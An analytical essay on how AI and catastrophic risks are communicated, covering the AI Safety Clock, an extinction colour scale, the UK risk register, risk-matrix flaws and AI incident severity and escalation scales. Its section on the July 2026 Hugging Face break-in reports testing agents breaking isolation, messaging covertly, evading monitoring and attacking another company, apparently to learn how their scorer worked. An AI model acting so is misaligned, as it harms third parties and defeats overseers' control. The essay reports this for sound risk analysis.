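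IMD presents this approach as more rigorous than the personal forecasts of people such as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, which it calls speculative opinions. But a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years is at least a definite claim, and one can check a person's accuracy over many such forecasts. IMD's description of its method includes no formula, no weights for the three qualities and no rule for converting them into minutes. The large number of news feeds doesn't make up for this, because two analysts with the same dashboard could reach 18 minutes and 10 minutes, and an outsider couldn't tell which had applied the method correctly.

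The March 2026 announcement shows how hard it is to trace a move to its causes. IMD (2026) cites four leading models released within 25 days, the arrival of AI agents in ordinary office software, and a Pentagon strategy to become an "AI-first" force. It also describes job cuts at an American payments company and China's share of the market for humanoid robots. Some of these are clearly relevant to whether an AI system could act without human control, but the job cuts have little to do with it. IMD does not say how much each contributed to the two-minute move.

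The AI Safety Clock's format makes it easy to misread. IMD says explicitly that it isn't predicting when uncontrolled AI will arrive, but a clock whose hand keeps moving in one direction looks much like a countdown. The hand moved 11 minutes in 18 months, so a reader could infer that it will reach midnight around September 2028. The clock's minutes also can't be converted into the Doomsday Clock's, because the two midnights stand for different things. Someone who has seen both clocks might still conclude that AI is much less urgent than the Doomsday Clock's dangers, because 18 minutes is almost thirteen times as long as 85 seconds.

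IMD could make its clock easier to check even if it cannot calculate the risk. It has already named developments that might move the hand next, including agents that work continuously across several organisations with little human oversight, and leading models that make longer-term plans or coordinate with other AI systems. If it defined these precisely and said in advance how far each would move the hand, outsiders could at least check whether it had followed its own rules. The minutes would still rest on judgement, but IMD would have to commit to that judgement before seeing the next six months' developments.

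## A proposed colour scale for risks of human extinction

The Doomsday Clock has a single setting for all dangers, so nobody can use it to compare AI with supervolcanoes. *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes a six-colour scale that would allow such comparisons. The scale covers existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Turchin and Denkenberger took the idea from the Torino scale for asteroids, but anchored theirs to extinction because lost potential is almost impossible to measure.

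| Colour | Meaning | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Theoretical risk | below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | Small risk, needs observation | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid like the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction |
| Yellow | Medium risk, needs some prevention | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
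| Orange | Serious risk, needs large efforts | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | High risk | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Immediate, extreme risk | imminent | Whole economy on an extreme war footing | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

The scale's levels of effort come from Tonn and Stiefel's ranking of what a society might do to prevent extinction. Green, yellow and orange each span a factor of a hundred, but red spans only a factor of ten because the designers wanted finer distinctions among the worst risks. Each rating covers every danger of one type. All asteroids, known and unknown, share a single rating of green, whereas the Torino scale rates each asteroid separately.

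Turchin and Denkenberger designed the scale for policymakers, experts and the public. They accept that individuals can do little to prepare for extinction, but argue that people may make better choices when they vote and donate if they know which dangers are larger.

### The case against quoting a probability

A gambler can check the odds of a die by throwing it many times, but nobody can measure the probability of human extinction this way, and nobody would survive to record the result. The historical record is also misleading because people can only look back from a planet where no such disaster has happened. It would look reassuring even if extinctions were common on other planets.

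Experts have offered many opinions on most risks from new technology, but there is very little data. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a survey that put the chance of extinction this century at 19%, and call such precision meaningless. Even for a well-studied danger, an estimate can span a very wide range. One they cite for the frequency of asteroid impacts that kill at least 10,000 people in the mainland United States ranges from once in 1,900 years to once in 520,000 years, a factor of about 270.

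A bare percentage may also omit things a government would want to know, such as the period it covers and whether it accounts for efforts to prevent the disaster. The period matters because some disasters are nearly certain but very distant. The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant, but so far in the future that spending money on it now would be pointless. Risks also affect one another. If engineered diseases could end civilisation within thirty years, that lowers the chance that anyone will be left to build a dangerous AI system.

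Their remedy is to give only the rough size of a probability, over a fixed period of 100 years. This deals well with false precision, but not with most of the other objections. "Between 0.1% and 10%" is still a claim about an event that has no frequency, and it doesn't account for how risks interact. A range in figures would claim no more precision than a colour and would give readers more information. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest it would reduce trust only slightly.

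For AI, Turchin and Denkenberger, in *[Paper] Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, a post on a discussion forum, propose that the colour stand for the effort needed to prevent the risk. They argue that nobody knows the probability of the most serious risks but that experts do know how much prevention they require. A panel might announce that AI is a red risk, a pandemic yellow and asteroids green. But people normally decide how much effort a danger deserves by estimating how large it is. If the panel chooses the effort first and bases the colour on it, a government can't treat the colour as evidence that the effort is needed.

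### How AI becomes red

The colour table lists AI under red, next to the interval 10–100%. The paper also plots the main risks by probability and size on a grid, where "non-aligned AI" (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) is in the 1–10% row.

The difference comes from severity. The columns of the grid run from a global catastrophe (more than a billion deaths) through the collapse of civilisation, human extinction and the end of all life on Earth to the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and a collapse a 10% chance. Each column is therefore worth a factor of ten. They give no factor for outcomes worse than extinction, but if the same pattern continues upwards, the end of all life counts ten times as much as extinction:

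adjusted value = probability × severity factor

| Risk | Size in the grid | Probability in 100 years | Factor | Adjusted value | Colour in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aligned AI | All life on Earth | 1–10% | 10 | 10–100% | Red |
| Nanotechnology | All life on Earth | 0.1–1% | 10 | 1–10% | Orange |
| Synthetic biology | Human extinction | 1–10% | 1 | 1–10% | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Collapse | 1–10% | 0.1 | 0.1–1% | Orange |
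| Loss of a tenth of world harvests | Global catastrophe | 10–100% | 0.01 | 0.1–1% | Orange |
| Natural pandemic | Global catastrophe | 1–10% | 0.01 | 0.01–0.1% | Yellow |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Collapse | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |
| Asteroid impact | Collapse | 0.001–0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0001–0.001% | Green |

This rule reproduces all eight colours, so severity alone can explain why AI is red. But the adjusted value is not a probability. The factor is the chance of leading to extinction for smaller disasters, but for larger ones it is a moral judgement that losing all life is ten times as bad as losing humanity. The paper also suggests that AI could spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from arising. With a factor of 100 for that outcome, the adjusted value would be 100–1,000%.

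A reader who takes the interval beside red as AI's chance of causing extinction therefore gets a number ten times higher than the one in the grid. The heading above the intervals limits them to simple risks with known probabilities, but many readers will miss that.

AI's colour also depends heavily on which column it is in. When Turchin and Denkenberger posted a redrawn grid on the forum, they had mistakenly put AI in the column for human extinction. They moved it back after a reader asked why AI would spare other life. If AI was still in the 1–10% row, the mistake would have made it orange, and the matching effort would have been Manhattan-scale projects instead of rationing.

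A risk's colour can depend on its urgency as well as its severity. A danger that could strike at any moment can be purple, and one that calls for action within about five years may go up by one colour. Turchin and Denkenberger put advanced AI in a slower group, covering the next two or three decades, for which they set no fixed increase. Experts can also agree to change a colour for other reasons, such as how preventable the risk is, under rules the paper leaves for later. If a panel made AI red, the public couldn't tell from the colour whether the reason was severity, urgency or simply the experts' agreement.

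Purple has a similar problem. The paper reserves it for extreme urgency, yet would apply it to AI if experts were sure that very capable AI would appear within 100 years and would probably be harmful, even though the danger could then be a century away.

### What red would mean to a lay reader

Red has a much stronger meaning on other scales. It means a certain collision on the Torino scale, and it meant "severe" on the American terror alert scale, where officials avoided using it for fear of causing panic. Someone who knows either scale could easily conclude that experts expect AI to kill everyone, perhaps soon. The grid's estimate is 1–10% over a century, which means that they expect it not to happen.

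Red could also mislead in the other direction, because people used to traffic lights may assume that nothing is worse unless they check the key and see that purple is higher. Turchin and Denkenberger give the total of all global risks the same red as AI alone, because they think some kind of global catastrophe will most likely happen within 100 years.

Newer expert estimates don't settle which colour AI should have. In a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But the survey counted harm as catastrophic from about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the billion deaths in the smallest column of the grid.

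### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The grid is a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such matrices can fail even when every hazard is in the correct cell. Suppose a town counts a hazard's yearly chance as "high" above 50% and its loss as "high" above £50 million. It colours the hazard green if neither is high, yellow if one is and red if both are.

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
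|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 1% | £1 million | £10,000 | Green |
| River flood | 49% | £49 million | £24 million | Green |
| Fallen trees | 51% | £1 million | £510,000 | Yellow |

The pipe and the flood are both green, although the flood costs 2,400 times as much on average. The same weakness, range compression, puts a burned hand and a near-meltdown together at INES level 3. A worse error is that the fallen trees are rated higher than the flood, although they cost about a fiftieth as much, because they are just over one boundary while the flood is just under two. The rating doesn't reflect where a hazard lies within its cell, which sometimes determines which hazard is larger.

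According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. His examples include real standards and invented cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

The extinction scale shows range compression, since a 0.11% chance of extinction and a 9.9% chance are both orange, although the second is ninety times the first. Among risks of extinction alone, a larger probability never gets a lower colour, but it may if severity or urgency can also change the colour.

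A 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people is yellow on the grid, and a 0.11% chance that all 8 billion people die is orange. The first risk averages 90 million deaths and the second 8.8 million. Whether the colours are in the wrong order depends on how much weight future generations get. Turchin and Denkenberger give them great weight, since extinction would prevent every later life. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today would say that the larger risk has the less severe colour. Cox advises using matrices only "with careful explanations of embedded judgments", which a colour alone cannot provide.

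The urgency rule can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If a 0.11% risk calls for action within five years, it can go up to red, while a slower 9.9% risk stays orange. Urgency is a good reason to deal with the smaller risk first, but the scale should not lead the public to think that this risk is larger.

The colours also depend on how experts group the dangers. A 12% risk of extinction is red, but if they divide it into three causes of 4% each, all three are orange. The risk from AI is particularly easy to divide, for example into accidents, deliberate misuse and war.

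### Does the exact figure matter?

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the action needed rarely depends on the exact probability. They argue that governments should respond to an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth in almost the same way as to one with a 25% chance.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a programme costing $100 billion would halve a risk of extinction, and count only the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk is 0.11%, the programme would save 4.4 million lives on average, at about $23,000 each. If the risk is 9.9%, it would save 396 million, at about $250 each. Rich countries regularly spend far more than $23,000 to prevent one death, so they should probably pay for the programme in both cases.

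But a government that can afford only one such programme should choose the 9.9% risk, and labelling both risks orange won't help it do so. This is a serious gap, because the designers want their scale to help people set priorities. Their own example also crosses a boundary between colours. For an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, 5% is orange and 25% is red, so the scale assigns very different efforts to two nearly identical situations. The reply is a good argument for acting before anyone has a precise number, but it doesn't show that these boundaries are the right ones.

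### The UK National Risk Register

The British government has published some form of risk matrix for national emergencies since 2008. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is meant mainly for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and rate it on two scales.

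| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood ratings are easier to check than a terror alert because the government publishes their intervals. Impact is more complicated because it covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and environmental damage. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, from an earlier edition, describes scoring each kind from 0 to 5 and combining the scores.

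The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) contains a clear example of range compression. It puts a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill in the same cell as a failure of the water supply, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. Officials raised the water risk to catastrophic in this edition after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. The register has no higher rating for the pandemic, just as INES has nothing above level 7 for Chernobyl.

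The different assessment periods can also mislead readers. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 4% chance in two years gets a 3 for likelihood. If that chance stays steady, it amounts to nearly 10% in five years. A flood with the same five-year chance would get a 4, so a reader comparing these ratings would wrongly conclude that the flood is more likely.

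A matrix like this could not replace the extinction scale. Its lowest likelihood band includes every risk with a probability below 0.2% in five years, or about 4% in a century at a steady rate. That one band covers the extinction scale's white, green and yellow levels and much of orange. Excluding unlikely extremes makes sense for a hospital planning its stores, but it also leaves out most of the risks Turchin and Denkenberger want to compare.

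AI does not have its own cell in the matrix. The government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do damage gradually over years. It classes both AI and climate change as chronic. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, and assesses them by a different method. The register does cover AI where it makes an acute risk worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

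The register's treatment of AI has drawn criticism since AI first appeared in it in 2023. In Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that the edition "barely mentioned" AI. In February 2026 a minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He did not promise this in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), but said that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios.

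Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for job losses or a slow rise in misinformation. It fits a sudden loss of control much less well, since that would be a distinct event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Officials still have a good reason to leave AI off the matrix, because they would have little basis for choosing a likelihood band. But people who see a matrix without AI may conclude that the government considers the danger small. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has given a very different impression, telling MPs that AI is at a "tipping point" and could cause significant harm, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports.

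### What readers make of a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested a matrix with the register's likelihood bands on 2,699 people in Britain. In the first of two online experiments, 1,426 people saw invented flood risks either on a matrix or in a short paragraph. Most could read off a risk's likelihood or impact, but they struggled to compare risks. Of 18 comparison questions, people shown an ordinary matrix got 7.6 right on average and people shown the paragraph got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

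The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the larger ones. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer directly from the labels. Moving the key onto the axes made no overall difference.

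The register still numbers its levels from 1 to 5, and the extinction scale has no numbers. Readers can't tell from the colours alone that a typical orange risk is a hundred times larger than a typical yellow one. Labelling green, yellow and orange as 1, 100 and 10,000 might help, but that would need testing.

Nobody seems to have tested the extinction scale on readers. The paper reports no such study, and there is no sign that any government or agency has adopted the scale. In a cheap first experiment, researchers could describe the same risks to different groups using a colour, a colour with its interval, or a percentage range, then ask each group how likely each disaster is and which one deserves more money.

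### How audiences react to worst cases

A scale that people understand may still not persuade them to act. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to talk about diseases that could threaten humanity as a whole. They interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, and also spoke to people who had warned of bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

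The interviews suggest that people put off acting on a danger that seems remote, whether because it is rare, far in the future or likely to hurt someone else. Much of the world thought a nuclear war would threaten only the two superpowers until scientists warned that the whole planet could cool. American officials took bioterrorism more seriously after letters containing anthrax shut down parts of the government in 2001. The extinction scale's 100-year period and examples from the age of the dinosaurs could easily make dangers seem remote. Its comparison of purple with the Cuban missile crisis is probably more effective, because many people know that story.

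Fatalism is the opposite danger. Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise campaigners to offer solutions, avoid extremes and describe scenarios that are serious but manageable. They also recommend the familiar word "pandemic" over "global catastrophic biological risk", which some interviewees found awkward and hard to translate. The extinction scale pairs red with rationing and population control, neither of which is an obvious way to prevent a disaster caused by AI. A reader who sees that entry could well decide that the situation is hopeless or that the experts aren't serious.

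This advice rests on what experts remember about their audiences, since the team did not test any messages on the public. A middling scenario may also keep people listening, but it understates what the experts believe if their real concern is extinction. Critics accused the scientists who warned of nuclear winter of abandoning their role as neutral observers, and rival theories weakened confidence in their assessment. A panel that declared AI red could expect similar treatment, because Turchin and Denkenberger themselves report that expert estimates of the danger range from "impossible" to "inevitable".

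## Severity scales for AI incidents

Experts disagree about the danger from AI partly because they are judging events that have not happened. After an incident, a rater only has to establish what harm it did. Researchers have built several scales for rating this harm. These scales are more like INES, the scale for nuclear events, than a scale for extinction risks.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the event is an incident if the patient takes it and a hazard if a pharmacist notices in time. The OECD classed near misses as hazards because its experts could not reliably tell them apart from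 other events that did no harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

Some approaches also count near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events in which AI systems "nearly cause" harm. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, treated harm and near harm the same. It called an event "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were.

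Raters also have to decide what counts as a single incident. A chatbot fault that hurts ten thousand people could be counted as one grave incident or ten thousand small ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, counts each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident and uses a language model to match records from three databases. The model has to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because a false match removes an incident from the data, while a missed match leaves a duplicate.

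### Five levels of harm

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, rates every incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 to 5 in each of several categories of harm. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The first ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy, came from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation as later additions.

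In a survey about future AI risks, the research group MIT FutureTech gave experts the following anchors for the five levels. It based them on work by CSET and Simon Mylius, who built the Tracker's first rating tool.

| Level | Harm to people | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | below $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
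| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

A $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud would be level 3 for financial loss. The financial levels mostly rise by a factor of a hundred, but the levels for deaths are uneven. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so it groups together disasters of vastly different sizes. No level covers financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did not involve AI, caused more than $10 billion in damage and would therefore have no level.

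The same level does not mean the same amount of harm in different categories. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, and level 5 at a million deaths or $100 billion. If the categories were equivalent, a death would count as much as $1 million at the thresholds for levels 3 and 4 but only $100,000 at the threshold for level 5. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explicitly claims no equivalence between categories.

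The number of levels also differs between scales. A 2025 paper that adapts probabilistic risk assessment (a method nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents) to AI has six levels of harm severity. A "level 5" therefore means little unless people know which scale it comes from.

### Ratings by a language model

Human experts would struggle to rate thousands of incidents in 13 categories, so a language model does it. In the version Mylius described in April 2025, the tool sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The model first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated each harm using only that list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The model also wrote a short reason for each decision so that people could trace its mistakes.

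Spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two levels. Differences were more common in categories such as civil rights, where ratings depend on how a report is worded, than in categories with countable harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains that data on tangible harm are more consistent because people can observe the harm directly.

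A two-level error on this scale could make a loss of $500,000 look like one of more than $100 million. Gomez and colleagues consider a 20% disagreement rate unacceptable for deciding whether to trigger an emergency response, although it matters less for spotting broad trends.

A company called Arcola AI now runs the Tracker's pipeline. The main page of the Tracker's website says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study, but the page on harm says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The harm page promises an article, and outsiders can't check the claim until it appears.

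A model can match human raters and still often be wrong, because two experts may not agree very well with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested a different pipeline on the simpler task of deciding whether incidents belonged in a count of injuries from self-driving vehicles. Agreement averaged 0.69 between the model and a human and 0.56 between two humans, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

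Better ratings also cannot fix flaws in the underlying reports. The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting incidents, mostly from the news. Reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, but Gomez and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that discrimination itself decreased.

### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, wanted a rule for deciding when a government or company should involve other countries in an AI incident. They narrowed 27 possible considerations to eight criteria and arranged them in a flowchart. The flowchart leads to one of three outcomes: "escalate" (mobilise an international response), "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

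| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | No sector is excluded |
| 3 | Has one of three emergency triggers occurred? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, rate the whole cluster |
| 5 | Has harm in any category reached level 4? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does containing or responding to its spread need other countries? | If so, escalate or alert |
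| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Could a near miss have reached level 4, and could it recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

The three triggers under criterion 3 apply before anyone has confirmed harm. The first is that an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if nobody has confirmed that the thief can't use or spread them. The third is that a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down a system or a network of agents. International health law provides a precedent by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox without first judging how serious it is.

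The argument for early triggers is that a developer may detect the theft of a model but never learn what the thief did with it. If the rules require proof of harm, the report could come after an attack, too late to help. Gomez and Machado add, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that no single organisation can see the whole path from such an event to the damage.

Under criterion 4, incidents count as a cluster if they share a cause and occur within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause. On the anchors above, three accidents that kill 40 people each are level 3 when rated separately, but as a cluster with 120 deaths they are level 4 and escalate.

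For criterion 7, raters ask in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the damage to society. They start with the worst answer that fits the first reports and revise it later. The IAEA took the opposite approach for nuclear accidents, recommending statements such as "at least level 3". The IAEA's lower bound avoids exaggeration, but starting with the worst answer makes officials less likely to stand down too early.

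### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten documented cases and to variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code in a spying campaign | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
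| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police foiled an alleged ricin plot; AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user's violent chats before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI | Escalate |
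| Websites linked to Russia planted propaganda for AI systems to learn from | Escalate |

The flowchart worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, and poorly for harm that builds up across many people. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, some of them of children, and regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations. Yet neither this case nor the psychological harm case reached level 4 in any category. Each reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale does not add these up or adjust for victims who are children. Both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders.

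The paper is inconsistent about Grok, since another passage reports that the images did pass the severity threshold when the researchers counted them together. It also discards the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, although the framework excludes no sector. These discrepancies are a bad sign for a procedure that officials in different countries should be able to apply in the same way.

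Some harms have no definite start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a harm like this counts as spreading across borders, it will trigger escalation indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. But AI companies would first have to measure the same things in the same way, which they currently don't.

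The test used only ten cases, and the researchers chose them and judged the outcomes themselves. It is therefore better for finding gaps in the flowchart than for showing that the escalations were right. The researchers recommend repeating the exercise with governments and companies.

### Rating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it described this finding in a technical report in August.

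METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

Suppose the break-in injured nobody, exposed little personal data and cost a few hundred thousand dollars to investigate and repair. Physical harm is then level 1 and financial loss level 2, so the highest rating is "minor". A cost of more than $1 million would raise the rating to level 3. To reach level 4, the losses would have to exceed $100 million, or the breach would have to expose more than a million people's data.

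The Tracker has no rating for failed safeguards, but raters could adapt the method INES uses for near misses. They could start with the level of the worst plausible outcome and subtract one for each independent safeguard that held. At least four safeguards failed here:

- the separation between agents
- the barrier around the test
- OpenAI's monitoring, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents
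- Hugging Face's own defences

An attacker who controls a widely used source of software can pass harmful files to everyone who downloads from it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, compromised updates reached about 18,000 organisations. Damage above $100 million therefore seems a plausible worst case for Hugging Face, so the starting point is level 4.

| Basis of rating | Level | Financial loss at that level |
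|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 2 | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Safeguards, if one held | 3 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Safeguards, if none held | 4 | $100 million to $10 billion |

The two ratings differ by one or two levels, and a two-level difference represents a factor of ten thousand in money. The agents' apparently narrow purpose limited the damage, but it does not count as a safeguard because nobody designed it to protect Hugging Face. The second rating is much less certain than the first. Someone who thought the worst case was level 5 would rate the same event one level higher, and experts could argue at length about whether a safeguard had worked.

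The flowchart's outcome depends on the date it is applied. Before 20 July, OpenAI could not confirm that it could stop agents whose attack it had not yet traced, so the third trigger arguably applied and the outcome was "escalate". Once OpenAI had the agents under control, that trigger no longer applied. If the harm was level 2 and had not crossed a border, the incident would then proceed to criterion 8 and be classed as an "alert".

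### What companies must report

The two main laws on AI incidents mostly define which events must be reported, without grading their severity. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

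A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines for these developers. They are to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of finding, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count, in which case a signatory that reached OpenAI's conclusion on 20 July would have had until about 25 July to report it.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report incidents. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. But an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Few such reports are therefore likely before then.

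California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

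If the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, it could qualify only under the fourth heading. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. But someone would have to show that secret messages between agents amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially grown.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed that threshold but rate only "substantial" on the anchors above, so a newspaper that reported both labels accurately could still confuse its readers.

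Neither law requires companies to report near misses separately. Under the code, information about a near miss may not arrive until the final report on a serious incident, up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because the developers who see the warning signs have the least incentive to disclose them. Aviation authorities encourage pilots and airlines to report mistakes by investigating accidents without assigning blame, but it may be harder to promise this to a company whose agents have broken into another company.

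### One number or several

These scales are mainly for specialists. According to TIME, the Tracker's makers hope to help policymakers sort large numbers of reports and spot trends. Gomez and colleagues write for governments and AI developers. Their published checks test whether raters agree and whether the criteria catch the right incidents, but not what lay readers think "level 3" means.

The labels may mislead readers. "Minor" includes severe injuries, and "substantial" includes 99 deaths. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a count of negligible privacy harms includes incidents that had nothing to do with privacy.

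A more basic objection is that AI harms are too varied to measure with a single number. A rater who puts a fatal car crash, a fake nude photograph and a rigged election on one scale has to decide how bad each is compared with the others. Gomez and colleagues concede that any such scale involves value judgements. They also warn that thresholds give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and damaged property, than to those that are spread thinly or fall mostly on marginalised groups.

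The Tracker keeps a separate score for each type of harm, so a bank regulator can look only at financial loss, and nobody has to price a death in dollars. This works well for a database but is less helpful for a decision or a headline, because someone still has to combine the scores. MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, and criterion 5 works in much the same way. This avoids adding unlike harms together, but it treats an incident with one level 3 harm the same as an incident with six.

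A public notice could give two or three scores instead of thirteen. For the Hugging Face break-in, it might read "harm 2 out of 5, failed safeguards 4 out of 5", with a sentence on what went wrong. People would see that the incident did little damage but was a serious warning, though they might remember only the higher score. Researchers could test this by showing some people both scores and others a single level, then asking everyone how much damage the incident did and how likely a worse one is.

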